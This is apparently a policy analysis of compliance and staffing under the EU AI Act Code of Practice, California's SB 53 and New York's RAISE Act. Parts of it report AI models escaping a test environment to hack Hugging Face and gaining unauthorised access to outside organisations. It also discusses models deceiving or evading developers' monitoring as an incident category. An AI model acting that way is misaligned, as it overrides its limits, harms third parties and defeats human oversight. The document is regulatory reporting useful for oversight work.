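Commitment 9 requires signatories to track, document and report serious incidents. The initial report covers when the incident happened, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, and the evidence of its role. It also lists any actions the company has taken, intends to take or recommends to the authorities. The final report adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns found in monitoring, such as a series of near misses.

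The root cause analysis is the most technical part. An evaluator or security engineer has to recover the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, find out which safeguards failed, and explain why the model behaved as it did. If the company still lacks some of this information when a report is due, it has to say so there.

The initial report is due two to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement, depending on the type of harm. The company must then send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. An incident is resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to deal with the risk.

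A single incident can lead to four reports in about four months. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its model caused a serious cybersecurity breach. It has five days to file an initial report and does so on 6 March, then files intermediate reports on 3 April and 1 May. If it resolves the incident on 10 May, the final report is due by 9 July.

Signatories must also look for incidents by reviewing sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and must make it easier for users and downstream providers to report problems. According to the Code's recitals, companies may lose or overwrite relevant information before they become aware of an incident, so they need a tracking system beforehand. Monitoring and tracking give an incident team steady work even in a year without a serious incident.

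The company must keep its incident documentation for at least five years. Under Commitment 10, it must also keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least 10 years after release. Many of the people who wrote these records will have left by then. The company must also keep track of its key risk decisions and its reasons for choosing particular methods, though it can wait for a request before compiling them. It must publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

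### Evaluators, writers and lawyers

The Code does not assign any of these tasks to a profession. The division in the table below is a judgement based on what each task involves.

| Task | Evaluator | Technical writer or programme manager | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | Rarely needed | Collects facts from engineers, keeps versions, answers customers | Protects trade secrets |
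| Reasons for proceeding | Weighs the test evidence | Records the decision and approvals | Checks that the company can defend each claim |
| Evaluation results and samples | Describes methods, interprets scores, picks out important trajectories | Assembles the report and looks for gaps | Advises on personal data and redactions |
| External reports | Discusses technical findings with the outside team | Tracks deadlines and arranges secure delivery | Drafts terms on confidentiality and independence |
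| Model Report updates | Repeats tests where the model has changed | Watches for triggers, writes the changelog | Advises on whether a doubtful change requires an update |
| Incident files | Works out what the model did and why | Runs the timetable and gathers evidence | Decides whether the company has to report, and to whom |
| Long-term records | Makes sure others could repeat the tests | Maintains the archive | Reconciles the retention periods of different laws |

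The technical writer or programme manager has substantial work in every row, so this is the clearest case for a full-time compliance role. However, if a company hired only writers, they would keep taking evaluators away from testing to explain the results. Documentation work should also grow more slowly than testing as the company releases more models, because writers can reuse templates and archives, while a more capable model may need harder tests.

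Signatories also have some policy work. The European Commission says they have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help companies apply the Code consistently. A company that wants to influence how the Office interprets a vague phrase such as "adequate staffing" has reason to send someone who understands both the Code and the evaluations.

### The AI Office's powers and first cases

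Since 2 August 2026 the maximum fine has been €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can also fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. This makes good records valuable even to a company that has done all the required tests.

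McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation and cut off the company's access to the EU market. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a confidential reporting tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for downstream providers. An employee who knew that a Model Report left out a bad result could therefore use the whistleblower tool to report it.

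The first formal requests for information, dated 24 August, included additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, took them as a sign that the Office expected companies to have already drafted their documentation. In October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers could not answer such questions without help from security engineers and evaluators.

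The AI Office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents last summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but it judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin wrote, citing Euronews.

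In November the Commission asked for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A company with complete incident files and an up-to-date Model Report would already have much of this information.

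Accounts differ on whether the companies are under investigation. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating both. In December, a Commission spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings.

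The outcome could affect how much internal testing companies have to document. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the incidents because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and the courts agree, developers will have a stronger legal reason to record how they isolate models during tests and who approved the set-up. If the exemption covers the incidents, EU law will leave much of that record-keeping to company policy.

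### How many people the AI Office has

Shortly before enforcement began, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer by Virkkunen (reported in Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In September the New York Times also put the unit at about 40 people (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

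The Code's chairs and vice-chairs called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 in the whole team implementing the AI Act. On these figures, the safety unit has about 40% of the staff they wanted. The Office as a whole appears to have about 70%, but the true share is probably lower, because some of its 140 staff promote innovation and don't enforce the Act.

Other counts are hard to reconcile. Stan's figure of 36 probably refers to the same unit on a different date or by a narrower definition. McNeil reported on 31 July that the Office was adding 38 people. If all 38 had joined the safety unit, it would have nearly doubled, but the New York Times still counted about 40 people there two months later. The new staff may have gone to other units or not yet arrived, or the 38 may have been the existing team.

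The Code's drafters assumed that up to 15 providers would have systemic risk duties. With 15, a unit of 40 would have fewer than three people per provider to read Model Reports, examine samples, follow up incidents and investigate possible breaches. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission for a staff of 160 by 2030, according to the Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Uuk also described a November open letter in which The Future Society and other groups argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them.

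The AI Office has too few staff to rerun most of the evaluations it reads about, so it has to rely heavily on documents. That gives developers a reason to pay for clear reports and complete records. If the safety unit grew to 100 people and tested more models itself, developers would also need more evaluators who could explain why the Office's results differed from their own.

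## California's SB 53: a published framework that binds the company

SB 53, formally California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets developers decide most of the model-testing standards that the EU Code sets for them. A large frontier developer must write, publish, and follow its own frontier framework. If it fails to do what the framework says, the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

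Before 2026, a developer that skipped a test promised in its framework mainly risked criticism. Now it also risks a lawsuit, so it has reason to employ people who know exactly what it promised and can prove that it complied.

### What the framework must cover

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online database of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text, which lists ten topics that every framework must address. The right-hand column below gives an example of the evidence a company might keep for each topic, though the statute does not prescribe this evidence.

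| Topic | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Use of national standards, international standards and industry best practices | List of standards considered, with reasons for leaving any out |
| Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Test results set against each threshold |
| Safeguards that follow from the test results | Proof that each safeguard was running at release |
| Review of the assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Dated minutes of the review |
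| Use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Contracts and the outside evaluators' reports |
| Updates to the framework and what triggers them | Version history with reasons for each change |
| Security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Access logs and results of security tests |
| Response to critical safety incidents | Incident log, including events the company decided not to report |
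| Internal governance to make sure these processes happen | Names of the people responsible and records of their decisions |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight | Assessments of internal AI agents and alerts from monitoring |

The framework only has to describe how the company approaches each topic. It must discuss third-party assessment, for example, but a company could apparently satisfy that clause by describing very limited use of it. The statute has no equivalent of the Code's clauses on evaluators' qualifications, access to the model, computing power or testing time. A company could employ a single evaluator and still comply, as long as it promised no more in its framework than one evaluator could deliver.

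SB 53 therefore creates little direct demand for better evaluators, but more for people who can turn a framework's promises into checks, keep the evidence, and compare the company's public statements with it. Compliance staff call such a check a control, which either stops the company from breaking a rule or reveals that it has. If a framework promises cyber tests before every release, the control might be a release system that blocks a model until an evaluator uploads the results.

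How much work this creates depends on how many promises the company makes and how often it releases a model. Suppose a framework contains 60 promises that someone has to check at each release, each check takes half a day, and the company releases six models a year. The checks would take 180 days, or about four-fifths of one person's working year. With 20 promises, they would take 60 days.

The company writes its own framework, so it can reduce this work by promising less. A promise to test for cyber risk is much easier to keep than a promise to give three security experts two weeks with the model. The risk of a penalty could lead companies to write vaguer frameworks, although a developer that has signed the EU Code must still meet the Code's more detailed standards.

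A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore weaken a promise, but it must do so publicly. Someone also has to track which version was in force when each model came out.

### Reports to the public and to the state

A frontier developer's transparency report on a new or substantially modified model includes the supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

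These are only summaries, without the sample outputs and detailed methods found in the EU's Model Report. A developer that already produces a thorough system card may have little to add. But the transparency report is public, so outsiders can compare it with the framework and look for gaps.

Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted material for five years. Lawyers can judge trade secret claims, but developers may need an evaluator to judge whether a test description would help an attacker.

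Large frontier developers send the quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services. A developer can set another reasonable schedule by informing the Office in writing. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

Internal use matters because a developer's staff may use a powerful model before its customers do. An AI agent that writes code inside the company might have access to valuable systems, including the ones that monitor it. An evaluator has to work out what the agent could do if it evaded that monitoring, and a programme manager can then summarise the assessment. These assessments give technical staff a recurring task between releases, but the statute sets no minimum standard for them.

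Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
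- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

These conditions are demanding, so a developer may go years without having to file a report. It still needs someone to investigate suspicious events and decide whether they qualify. The fourth category is the hardest to judge, because an evaluator has to determine whether the model was deceptive and how much the behaviour raised the risk.

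### Penalties and public statements

A large frontier developer can face a penalty for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement, or failing to follow its own framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the Attorney General can bring the case. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

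The maximum penalty of $1 million is low for a large company. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005% of revenue, compared with the EU's ceiling of 3%. A compliance team of four people costing $250,000 each would cost as much per year as one maximum penalty. The penalty alone is therefore a weak reason to hire a team, although violations can add up. A company that skipped a promised test and then reported doing it could have both broken its framework and made a false statement. Legal costs and reputational damage might also exceed the penalty.

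The rules on false statements affect more of a company's work than the reporting duties do. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The law does not limit these rules to the documents it requires, so they could apply to a blog post or an executive's interview.

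The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. To use this exemption, a company would want to show what its staff knew when they approved the wording. A reviewer therefore needs to collect the evidence behind each safety claim before publication, and must understand evaluations well enough to spot an overstatement. A press officer might treat "the model failed our tests of weapons knowledge" and "the model cannot help build a weapon" as the same claim, although the first is much weaker.

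### An example: one sentence about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute shows how much evidence a single sentence can require. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* described it as the company's first launch treated as High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI chose this classification without definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold.

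The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged within days that OpenAI had broken SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI’s framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

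OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the system card. It also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive test for this, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

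The Midas Project argued that these tests could not settle the matter, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, found the framework unambiguous.

The table below shows what a company would need to defend OpenAI's sentence. It illustrates the work involved and does not describe OpenAI's procedures.

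| What the company has to show | Control | Record | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| It classified the model as the framework requires | Staff cannot release a model without a risk category | Test results, reasons, versions of the model and framework | Internal safety board |
| It identified the right safeguards | A lawyer and an evaluator agree on what the framework means before release | Dated note of their interpretation | Head of legal or compliance |
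| The model lacked long-range autonomy, if the framework makes this a condition | Evaluators run proxy tests and look for contrary evidence | Results, limits of the tests, any disagreement | Internal safety board |
| The required safeguards were running at launch | The release system blocks the launch until an engineer confirms each one | Settings and logs for the version customers received | Engineer in charge of safeguards |
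| The published sentence was accurate | A reviewer compares the draft with the records | Drafts, comments and supporting evidence | Executive responsible for the release |

Most of this is compliance work, but the third row is a research problem. A compliance officer can confirm that the autonomy tests were run and that the safety board approved the conclusion, but only someone who understands the tests can say whether the results reveal much about long-range autonomy. Better measurement would help the company defend its release decision, so a law can still give a company a reason to pay for research even if it sets no standard for evaluations.

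The second row shows OpenAI's greatest legal exposure, because the good-faith exemption covers statements but not breaches of a framework. If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, an honest misunderstanding might protect OpenAI from a penalty for its system card but not from one for leaving out the safeguards. A lawyer could have removed the ambiguity behind this risk in an afternoon.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The Attorney General's Office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It remains unclear whether the complaint led to anything.

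### Protection for employees who assess risk

Outsiders could question OpenAI's interpretation because both documents were public, but they could not have known whether an engineer had switched off a safeguard or cut a test short. The state depends on employees, often the evaluators, to report breaches of that kind.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's transparency rules. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report.

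An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees.

The rules also create some work for human resources and legal staff. Companies must inform covered employees of their rights, for example through a written notice that each employee acknowledges every year. Large frontier developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made a report every month, and brief officers and directors every quarter.

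Late amendments narrowed this protection. In December 2025 the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, reported that early drafts had covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Changes made between 2 and 5 September excluded most of these people. An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended protecting all employees and contractors, as well as third parties.

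Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, said the narrower scope of protection threatened transparency in a barely regulated industry. Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended a limit, arguing that broad protection would let more people use it unfairly against companies, and that companies had legitimate worries about their trade secrets.

The critics are right that independent evaluators lost protection. Evaluators who test a model under contract are not the developer's employees, so SB 53's rules do not cover them. This gap is significant because outside evaluators may be the first to see that a published result is misleading. An engineer who maintains test software could also face a dispute over whether the job includes responsibility for assessing risk, which gives evaluators a reason to want that responsibility written into their job descriptions.

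Under SB 53, employees can report violations of law even if no harm has occurred. An evaluator who discovers that the company skipped a test promised in its framework can therefore report it before anyone gets hurt. This weakens the Public Press's criticism that safety issues qualify only after they have led to injury or death, or if the employee predicts a catastrophe. Its own comparison of whistleblower laws lists violations of law among the things employees can report. An employee who warns about a danger needs reasonable cause but not proof. The main limit is the size of the danger. A model that might kill ten people would fall well short of the 50-person threshold for a catastrophic risk.

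An older law also gives some protection to employees outside the safety teams. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry who report a suspected violation of the law to the authorities or a superior. SB 53 leaves that section in place, so a product engineer who reports a breach of the framework could still rely on it.

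Enforcing these rights could be slow. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages and a proper time limit for claims, and predicts expensive litigation. An evaluator who could lose a well-paid job might therefore hesitate to report a problem, even with a strong case.

### Incidents and enforcement in 2026

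The incident rules had their first major test in July, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. The state concluded that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is plausible, since a costly break-in that injures nobody will usually fall short of the statute's definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said that Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing an earlier, broader bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

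Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated despite the threshold. His office announced a subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and said it was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry complied with California's laws. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the subpoena sought more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Lawyers can manage the response to such a demand, but they need evaluators and security engineers to reconstruct what happened.

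Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also calls the company a public nuisance and accuses it of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations, but other developers now have a strong reason to document how they secure their tests and to check what they tell the public about safety. In any later count of compliance jobs, the lawsuit's effect will be hard to separate from that of SB 53.

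*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. It identifies early choices that California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. It also recommends that the state strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

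These choices will affect hiring. If the state expected more detailed frameworks, companies would have more promises to check at each release. A lower threshold for reporting incidents would add investigations and filings. Stronger outside evaluation would create the most technical work, but much of it could go to research organisations and public agencies instead of the developers.

### The state's own hiring

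California also needs people who can read what the companies send. In spring 2026 the Attorney General's Office advertised two posts relevant to enforcing SB 53:

| Post | Main requirement | Annual pay | Closing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical adviser | At least three years of technical experience after college | $114,000 to $153,000 | 7 April |
| Technology attorney | Licence to practise law in California | $144,000 to $193,000 | 11 May |

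The technical adviser could help the office judge a dispute such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where the answer depends partly on what a proxy test can establish. The attorney would then have to build a case from that judgement. The advertisements show that the office wanted both kinds of expertise, but not that it filled either post.

The evidence is firmer for one person at the Office of Emergency Services. Michael Chen, a member of the Carnegie report's writing group, worked on the report while at the University of Oxford and has since joined the agency. The report does not give his new role, so he may or may not have been appointed because of SB 53.

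The state's workload will grow from 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised annual reports on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from covered employees. By that date, the Department of Technology must also make its first annual recommendations on whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its staff will need enough technical knowledge to judge whether a threshold of 10^26 operations is still a good way to identify the most capable models.

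## New York's RAISE Act: faster incident reports and a supervising office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes most of its duties from SB 53, so a developer that complies in California already has most of the documents it needs. New York adds a much shorter deadline for incident reports, a registration system, and an office that can make rules. The legislature's first version was stricter and would probably have created more work for evaluators.

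### From the 2025 bill to the 2026 law

The State Senate approved the bill on 12 June 2025, after the Assembly passed it, according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an article by the law firm Cooley, compares the two versions.

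The 2025 version applied to companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing power for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended Act uses California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that spent $300 million on training but had only $50 million in annual revenue would have had all the duties under the 2025 version. Now it only has to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, so it has much less reason to hire compliance staff. The change makes little difference to a company like Google, which meets both thresholds.

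The first version also banned the release of a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. To defend a release in court, a developer would have needed evidence that the remaining risk was reasonable, which only good evaluators can produce. The amended Act has no such ban. It does not require any specific tests either (Gluck, Future of Privacy Forum, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Removing the ban probably reduced the need for evaluation staff more than any other amendment did.

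Under the 2025 version, each company's safety protocol also had to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. A company could have named its general counsel without hiring anyone, but the person named would have had a clear reason to ask for a budget. The amended Act requires only that the framework describe internal governance, as California's law does.

Cooley says the amendment also removed an annual independent audit and a section protecting whistleblowers. However, in the copy of the 2025 law reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026), the penalties come directly after the transparency duties, so Cooley may be describing an earlier draft. Either way, the law that takes effect in January creates no work for outside auditors and requires no internal reporting channel. Spangler reports that Attorney General Letitia James nevertheless publicised a whistleblower portal for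 tech workers in September.

The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. This weakens the financial case for a large compliance team, although a repeat violation can still cost three times as much as in California.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when developers will have had a year of practice under SB 53. How much of that work they can reuse depends on how New York interprets its law. METR describes the New York framework as more detailed than California's, while the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two identical. Gluck notes that a developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic under California's law and how it "handles" each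 topic under New York's, which may make no practical difference. If the regulator took "handles" to mean working procedures, developers would need someone to document them.

### Incident reports within 72 hours

A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The 72 hours can therefore start before investigators have finished their work. California allows 15 days from discovery.

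The report is short, and the difficult part is deciding quickly whether to file one. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more can file an amended report later, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a summary for the insurance industry.

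New York requires faster reports than California, but it defines a critical safety incident in the same way, so it doesn't require more of them. The July hack of Hugging Face, which fell below California's threshold, would probably have fallen below New York's too. An earlier text of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, was broader and covered certain incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. Under that definition, staff would have had more events to investigate and report.

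The work could also shrink if the federal government adopts reporting rules. The New York office can accept compliance with a federal standard it considers substantially equivalent or stricter, and the developer would then send New York a copy of the federal report.

### An example: stolen model weights

Suppose a developer learns at 6 p.m. on Friday 5 March 2027 that outsiders have copied the weights of its best model. The company has signed the EU Code and offers the model in Europe and in all three states. Its reporting deadlines depend on what else it knows at that moment.

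| What the company knows | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights are gone, but nobody has been hurt | 5 days: Wednesday 10 March | No report required | No report required | No report required |
| Someone used the stolen model in an attack that seriously injured one person, and the danger has passed | Wednesday 10 March for the theft; 15 days for the injury: Saturday 20 March | 15 days: Saturday 20 March | 72 hours: Monday 8 March, 6 p.m. | 72 hours: Monday 8 March, 6 p.m. |
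| One person is seriously injured, and the attack is still disrupting hospitals and endangering patients | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure: Sunday 7 March | 24 hours to the police or another authority: Saturday 6 March, 6 p.m.; full report by 20 March | 24 hours to an authority: Saturday 6 March, 6 p.m.; full report by Monday | 24 hours to an authority: Saturday 6 March, 6 p.m.; full report by Monday |

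The EU Code treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach by itself. California and New York count it as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. For Illinois, the table uses the same definition and the same starting point for the deadline as New York. This is an assumption, based on METR's description of the state laws as otherwise very similar. If the injured person died, the EU deadline for that harm would be 10 days instead of 15.

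On a strict reading, the theft would not count as a critical safety incident until somebody was hurt. If the thieves had only threatened an attack, the states' 24-hour deadline would not apply, though the company would still have good reasons to call the police.

The state deadlines could also begin months after the theft. If the company learned in June that a stolen copy had helped to injure someone, it would have 72 hours to tell New York. The company could not learn this from its own logs, because the thieves would be running the model on other computers. Someone at the company would have to keep checking police warnings, security research and news reports for signs of the stolen model. An evaluator might then have to judge whether the model could have done what the attackers did.

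### On-call cover and decision rights

The 72 hours in the example include only one working day, so the company needs people it can reach at the weekend. They only have to answer the phone and start work, so the company does not need to staff a post around the clock, which would take at least 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks (168 ÷ 40 = 4.2).

A reasonable rota might have a security engineer, an evaluator and a lawyer on call at any time. If each person served one week in four, the rota would need 12 people, who could do their normal jobs the rest of the time. Security teams often have an on-call rota already, so the new burden falls mainly on lawyers and evaluators. A large developer can probably find all 12 people among its existing staff, but a small frontier developer has the same deadline and may have to pay an outside law firm to be available.

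The people on call also need authority to act. The Act does not say who takes which decision, but a company would want to settle at least four of them in advance:

- The lawyer on call decides, on the engineer's evidence, that the facts support a reasonable belief, and writes down the time.
- The security engineer can call the police without waiting for an executive.
- A named executive approves the report, with a deputy who can do so if the executive is on a plane.
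- Two people from different departments must agree before the company treats an incident as not reportable, and they record their reasons.

Deciding not to report carries the most legal risk, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large frontier developer fails to file a required report. A company that has told New York it reasonably believes an incident occurred would also struggle to tell California that it had not yet discovered the incident.

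### Disclosure statements and fees

New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the law, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three points of contact. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%.

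The company must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the information changes materially. A private developer that keeps raising money may have to update its list of owners several times between renewals. This is probably only a few days' work for a corporate lawyer. The three contacts could be existing employees, though it would make sense to choose people who are also on the incident rota.

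A company that operates without a current statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees it owes. The fees may well matter more, because large frontier developers have to share the regulator's operating costs, and the office has a reported budget of $9 million. If that budget is annual and six companies split it equally, each would pay $1.5 million a year, more than the maximum penalty for a first violation. The developers would then be paying for compliance jobs in New York's government as well as in their own companies.

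### The office and its staff

The 2025 version would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. The amended Act gives supervision to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and already receives their reports of cyberattacks. The office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. It opened its registration portal on 10 November, and developers have until 1 January to register.

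DIGIT can also add to developers' duties. New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows it to consider further reporting requirements, including requiring developers to provide more information after an incident and to send their frameworks to the office. California's agencies have no comparable power. DIGIT does not appear to have published draft rules by early December 2026, so developers preparing for January have to plan from the statute alone. If DIGIT required a root cause analysis after each incident, for instance, evaluators would have a larger part in New York's reports.

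The department has advertised at least three senior posts:

| Post | Annual pay | Experience required | Known status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy director | $172,787 to $213,995 | Ten years, including three in technology, and three years as a manager | Filled by Marc Gilman, announced on 21 September |
| Assistant director for policy | $127,507 to $160,911 | Ten years, including three in AI | Applications closed on 17 September; no known appointment |
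| Assistant director for operations | $127,507 to $160,911 | Ten years, including three in technology | Applications closed on 17 September; no known appointment |

Gilman, the former compliance head, also teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. The appointment came more than five months after applications closed on 7 April. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Deputy Director, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* describes a role coordinating the review of developers' filings and managing AI experts, analysts and project managers. It does not list experience in testing models among its qualifications.

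The policy post is closer to the technology. Its holder will lead policy work on developers' filings and manage AI experts (New York State Department of Financial Services, *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)*, 2026). A PhD can replace seven of the ten required years of experience, so a young researcher could qualify. The operations post covers budgets, computer systems, staffing and contractors (New York State Department of Financial Services, *Assistant Director for Operations, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)*, 2026).

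Even at the top of their pay ranges, these three people would earn about $536,000 a year in total, or 6% of the reported budget. If the office spent $200,000 on each employee, including overhead, $9 million would pay for 45 people, slightly more than the EU's AI safety unit has. The real number will be lower because some of the money has to go to contractors and software.

New York is also hiring outside DIGIT. On 17 November James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. She said hiring was under way and named Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the Attorney General's office, as the unit's incoming leader (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

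Most of the technical work may go to a new research centre at SUNY Binghamton, a state university. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital funding, and will evaluate advanced models and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). If its researchers question developers' test results, the developers will need evaluators who can respond.

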